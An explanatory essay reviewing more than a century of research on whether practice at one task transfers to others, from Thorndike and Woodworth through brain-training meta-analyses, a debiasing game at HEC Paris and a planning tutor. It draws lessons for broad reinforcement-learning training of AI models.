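People are the usual standard for general skill. Sutskever, for example, assumes when he compares models with two students that some people gain much more than a narrow skill from practice. Since 1901, psychologists have run experiments on whether practice at one task improves performance on others. Practice has usually helped people with similar tasks and done little for different ones, but the exceptions suggest what makes a skill carry over.

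### Shared elements

Schools once taught Latin partly in the hope that it would train the mind in general. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), Thorndike and Woodworth tested this kind of claim by measuring people's ability at several tasks, training them on one and then measuring again. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved more on shapes like the practised ones than on other shapes. In another, people practised marking words that contained both e and s. This helped them more with finding words that contained e and r than with finding words that contained a and n.

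Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two have identical elements. These elements can be quite general. For example, one participant noticed a tendency to guess in the same wrong direction and learned to correct for it, which also helped with unfamiliar shapes.

Researchers can test this theory only if they name the shared elements in advance, and the same is true of the claim about shared skills in wide training. Later psychologists wrote out the procedure for each task as a list of rules and predicted transfer between two tasks from the proportion of rules they shared. This method works for tasks like text editing, but nobody has such a list for running a company.

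Thorndike and Woodworth also pointed out that training on one task might help a person learn another faster, even if it didn't make them better at it initially. Their experiments didn't measure this. A chief executive who has just joined an unfamiliar firm would need this ability to learn faster.

### Brain training and its control groups

Brain-training games are a modern attempt to gain the general benefits once hoped for from Latin. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Brain-Training Claims Not Backed by Science, Report Shows*, the psychologist Daniel Simons explains the premise that practising one task that relies on memory should improve every other task that does, including those outside the laboratory. Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*. People got better at the tasks they practised, but there was little evidence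 that they improved on distantly related tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies that supporters cited met all the standards that the reviewers consider essential.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combines the results of many experiments on children who learned chess or music, or practised memory tasks. The table shows the children's average gains over a control group on other abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.1 would be 1.5 points on an IQ test.

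| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one gets some other activity. Children who know they are getting special training may try harder on the final test, and any new activity can be exciting. If the control group is passive, these effects look like transfer. Most of the gain disappears when the control group also gets a new activity and expects it to help.

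The evidence for near transfer was much stronger. Memory training improved children's scores on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever kind of control group the researchers used.

In a later analysis, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) pooled results from nearly 22,000 people of all ages, and included video games and games that involve physical exercise. The average far-transfer gain was 0.12. It fell to 0.00 when they counted only studies with active control groups and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They also wrote that ACTIVE, the largest trial in the field, had given no compelling evidence of far transfer.

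The results also depend on what the control group does. A laboratory in Padua repeatedly found that a memory exercise gave older adults medium to large gains, even on tests quite different from the exercise. Its control groups often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. Another study gave its control group a demanding visual search task instead and found no far transfer.

Some researchers disagree with Gobet and Sala. Au and colleagues found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that Au and colleagues counted some experiments more than once and combined results for near transfer, where expectations matter little, with results for far transfer. *Training Willpower* lists 16 meta-analyses of cognitive training, and ten of them found near transfer while four found far transfer. But even the uncorrected average effect of 0.12 standard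 deviations is less than two IQ points, so the dispute is about whether a very small effect is real.

### Simulators and statistics

Flight simulators are probably the best-known success. An airline can train an experienced pilot for a new type of aircraft almost entirely in a simulator, because its controls, instruments and procedures closely match those of the real aircraft. Surgeons practise keyhole operations on simulators for the same reason. *Transfer Learning in Humans*, an online review of about 50 papers, describes a method with military origins in which trainers interview experts, collect their hardest cases and turn them into simulations. Recruits sometimes learn more than ten times faster this way.

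This is near transfer, and it requires people who already do the job well and can describe its hard cases. The evidence supports building a faithful simulation of a job when one is possible, but gives little support to the idea that practice in a thousand other simulations could replace it.

Teaching people a general rule can produce broader transfer. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that the average of a large sample is a better guide to the true average than that of a small one. After a brief session, people used statistical reasoning more often and better on many kinds of everyday problems. Participants who saw worked examples from only one subject area improved just as much in other areas. *Transfer Learning in Humans* puts the gain at roughly 0.55 standard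 deviations.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* gives an example of this kind of problem. Someone has an excellent meal at a restaurant, goes back and is disappointed. First-year students nearly always look for a cause, such as a new chef. Students who have taken a statistics course often say that the first meal may have been good by chance, and graduate students in psychology usually give a fuller statistical answer. The owner of the chair firm could apply the same reasoning to one unusually good quarter.

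Comparing groups with different levels of statistical training is weaker evidence than Fong and colleagues' experiments, because students who choose to study statistics may already reason differently. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry, and found that psychology and medicine had large effects on reasoning. Training in those two fields lasts years and returns to the same rules in many settings.

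### A detective game and a racing team

The experiment most relevant to a chief executive's job tested whether a video game could improve a business decision. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues had found that a single game or instructional video reduced several biases by a medium to large amount, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. But people knew they were being tested. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the effect would last when nothing reminded people of the training.

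At HEC Paris, a business school, 316 of the 318 graduate students offered the game signed up. Players search for a missing neighbour whose employer, a drug company, has committed fraud, and make eight decisions that tend to bring out confirmation bias. After each episode, the game explains the bias, tells players how biased their own choices were and gives them practice problems. In one problem, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour has turned out well, and the player must test whether the honey was responsible. The informative test is to bake another cake without honey and keep everything else the same. Students played for 80 to 100 minutes.

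In one of their ordinary classes, with a different teacher and no mention of the game, the students also worked on a business case. Each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to enter a race or withdraw at a large cost. The possible winnings were a reason to race, but the data showed that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold. To see this, students had to compare a graph of past engine failures with another of races that had gone well. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

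Because the game sessions were spread over 20 days, some students played before the case and others after it or not at all. After excluding students who might have known the case, the researchers had 182 trained students and 108 untrained ones. Of the untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the trained ones. That makes trained students 19 percent less likely to choose the worse option. (The first printed version says 29 percent, but the journal's current abstract has the correct figure.)

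The effect seemed to last. Of the students who had played at most 11 days earlier, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier, a difference that could be due to chance. Trained students also gave fewer arguments in favour of racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it.

The students weren't assigned to the groups at random, so more careful students might have picked earlier sessions. Trained students did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the result remained when the researchers adjusted for this and for grades, and when they looked only at students who had played within a day before or after the case. The study also had no active control group. The students knew that the game was supposed to improve their decisions, but they had no reason to connect it with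 the case, so expectations are a less likely explanation here than in studies of brain training.

The racing-team task and the missing-neighbour game both required looking for evidence against the favoured answer, a step the game had taught explicitly with several kinds of problem. This was far transfer only in the sense that the two tasks had little subject matter in common. Most trained students still made the wrong choice, and nobody studied their decisions in real companies.

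Other studies suggest that effects like this are common but modest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found 54 randomised trials with students. The average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations, and none of the trials had a clearly low risk of bias in its methods. *Debiasing policymakers* (Scartascini, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with about 25,000 people enrolled in a course for policymakers. Training improved answers to decision problems by 0.6 standard deviations. Both results come mainly from answers to set problems, not from decisions with real consequences.

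Job experience may also improve reasoning on unrelated questions. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of one European country's national risk analysts in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*. The analysts showed less confirmation bias than master's students, even on questions unrelated to national risks. Years of weighing evidence about floods and wars might have taught them a general habit, but less biased people may also be more likely to become risk analysts. Both groups improved after a 40-minute session that included the racing case, this time as a teaching exercise. The study had no untrained group, so some of that improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice.

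### A tutor for planning

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) trained planning directly. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, each with a hidden gain or loss. Before moving, they could pay $1 to reveal any one of the amounts. The first step could gain or lose them at most $4 and the last as much as $48, so the best strategy was to check the possible end points first. A program worked out this strategy and tutored people as they planned. If someone revealed an unhelpful amount, the program made them wait and showed them where they should have looked.

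The next table compares people who practised with the tutor to people who practised without feedback. Choosing paths at random would score 0, and 100 is about the best possible score. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

| Test | Tutor | No feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of web | 94.4 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Planning a five-step flight route | 74.6 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
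| The flight route, a day after training | 81.2 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

The flight task was longer and had a different story, but it looked much like the web, while the road trip didn't. In the road trip, participants had to look up hotel prices and plan a cheap trip that ended in a city with an airport. Hotel prices varied most in those cities, so checking the end first was again a good strategy. Nearly everyone who had trained with the tutor used this strategy on the web, but they checked an airport hotel first in only 46 percent of road trips, compared with 39 percent for people who had practised without feedback.

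Participants mainly struggled to see that a strategy they already had would help. Callaway and colleagues think the small gain on road trips would probably be even smaller in real life, because having both tasks in one online experiment made it easier for people to guess that the tasks were related. In another experiment, people kept using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where some of the researchers work, says that people rarely apply the strategies they were taught to tasks that look very different.

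Students who use AI tutors show a similar pattern. *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition* reports the clearest gains on new questions about the same skill, and only weak gains when the topic changed or time had passed.

### Varied practice

The people in these experiments mostly practised one kind of task, but some psychologists think that varied practice prepares people better for surprises, even if they learn more slowly at first. *Diverse Experience Leads to Improved Adaptation*, by McDonald, Bugbee and colleagues, describes supporting evidence from a luggage-screening experiment by Brunstein and Gonzalez. Some people learned to spot a single category of weapon, such as guns, while others learned several. Those who had learned several could recognise unfamiliar items as dangerous, but those who had learned only one did poorly.

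McDonald and colleagues' own experiment used a computer model of human memory instead of people. The model learned to find the most valuable of four goals on a grid, starting from positions of either constant or varied difficulty. The version with varied practice did best when it had to start somewhere new. The researchers mainly attribute this to its having visited more of the grid, which made the new start more likely to resemble a place it had already been. The same may be true of luggage screening, since someone who has seen both guns and knives is more likely to have seen something like the next weapon. As in experiments that vary the number of training environments for AI models, it is hard to tell a general skill from the effect of training that covered more cases.

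People also adapt better if they have practised making mistakes. *Transfer Learning in Humans* describes a meta-analysis by Keith and Frese of studies with 2,183 people, most of whom were learning to use software. Trainers encouraged some of them to explore, make errors and think about what had gone wrong, and taught the others to avoid errors. Those encouraged to make errors did 0.44 standard deviations better overall, and 0.8 better when a new task required them to change the procedure they had learned. But this worked only if it was clear when something had gone wrong, and a chief executive, for example, often doesn't find that out for years.

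### Adults and new models

The students in the Paris experiment were 28 years old on average, so the hour and a half they spent on the game was about a hundred-thousandth of their waking lives. The control group had done nearly the same amount of reading, arguing, planning and dealing with other people. A trial like this can detect only what the game added, not how much general skill came from everything before it, which may be a great deal.

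The failure of brain training doesn't show that wide training will fail. Wide training would be a much larger part of a model's experience than brain training is of a person's. Barnett and colleagues have in mind 10,000 years' worth of tasks, and RL changes the same weights that hold everything the model knows. Most brain-training programs also repeat a few simple exercises, which makes them a poor test of varied training.

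Longer and broader teaching has done better. *Transfer Learning in Humans* describes a trial with 895 Venezuelan schoolchildren, some of whom took a course in decision-making four days a week for a year. Those who did gained 0.11, 0.35 and 0.43 standard deviations more on three tests of general ability than children who took another course. The content of the other course is unclear, and the gains are modest for a year's work.

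People may also be a poor guide to which skills transfer in models. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that bridge players who learn to judge their chances accurately at the card table don't become better at political or business forecasts. *Transfer Learning in Humans* reports an unsuccessful search for the research behind this claim. If the claim is right, Chandak and colleagues' model did something that people find difficult, because training on news events made its stated confidence more accurate on science questions too.

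But a model that starts RL has already learned from more text than anyone could read, and in that respect it is more like the adults in these trials than a newborn child. That fits the experiment with a virtual computer, where practice helped the stronger model on a narrower range of tasks.

The lesson about control groups also applies to models. Expectations about training don't affect a model's results as they can a person's, but almost any training can teach a model to finish within a length limit or give answers in the required form. This can raise its scores without improving the skill being tested. To show that planning tasks improve planning, researchers should compare the trained model with both the original and one that has trained on something else for just as long.

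Both people and models also seem able to have a method and still not use it when it's needed. The road-trip planners often failed to check the end of the trip first, and Pang and Wang's model stopped deriving its answers when the problems became longer. In both cases, good results on similar tasks hid the failure. The successes in people mostly involved training that used varied examples to teach a rule the new problem also required. This agrees with the mathematical result that no number of training tasks can teach a feature that none of them uses.

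Nearly all the human trials measured how well people did on a new task. Very few measured how quickly people learned one, which is the ability that training on many related tasks most needs to produce. In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth left open the possibility that training could speed up later learning.
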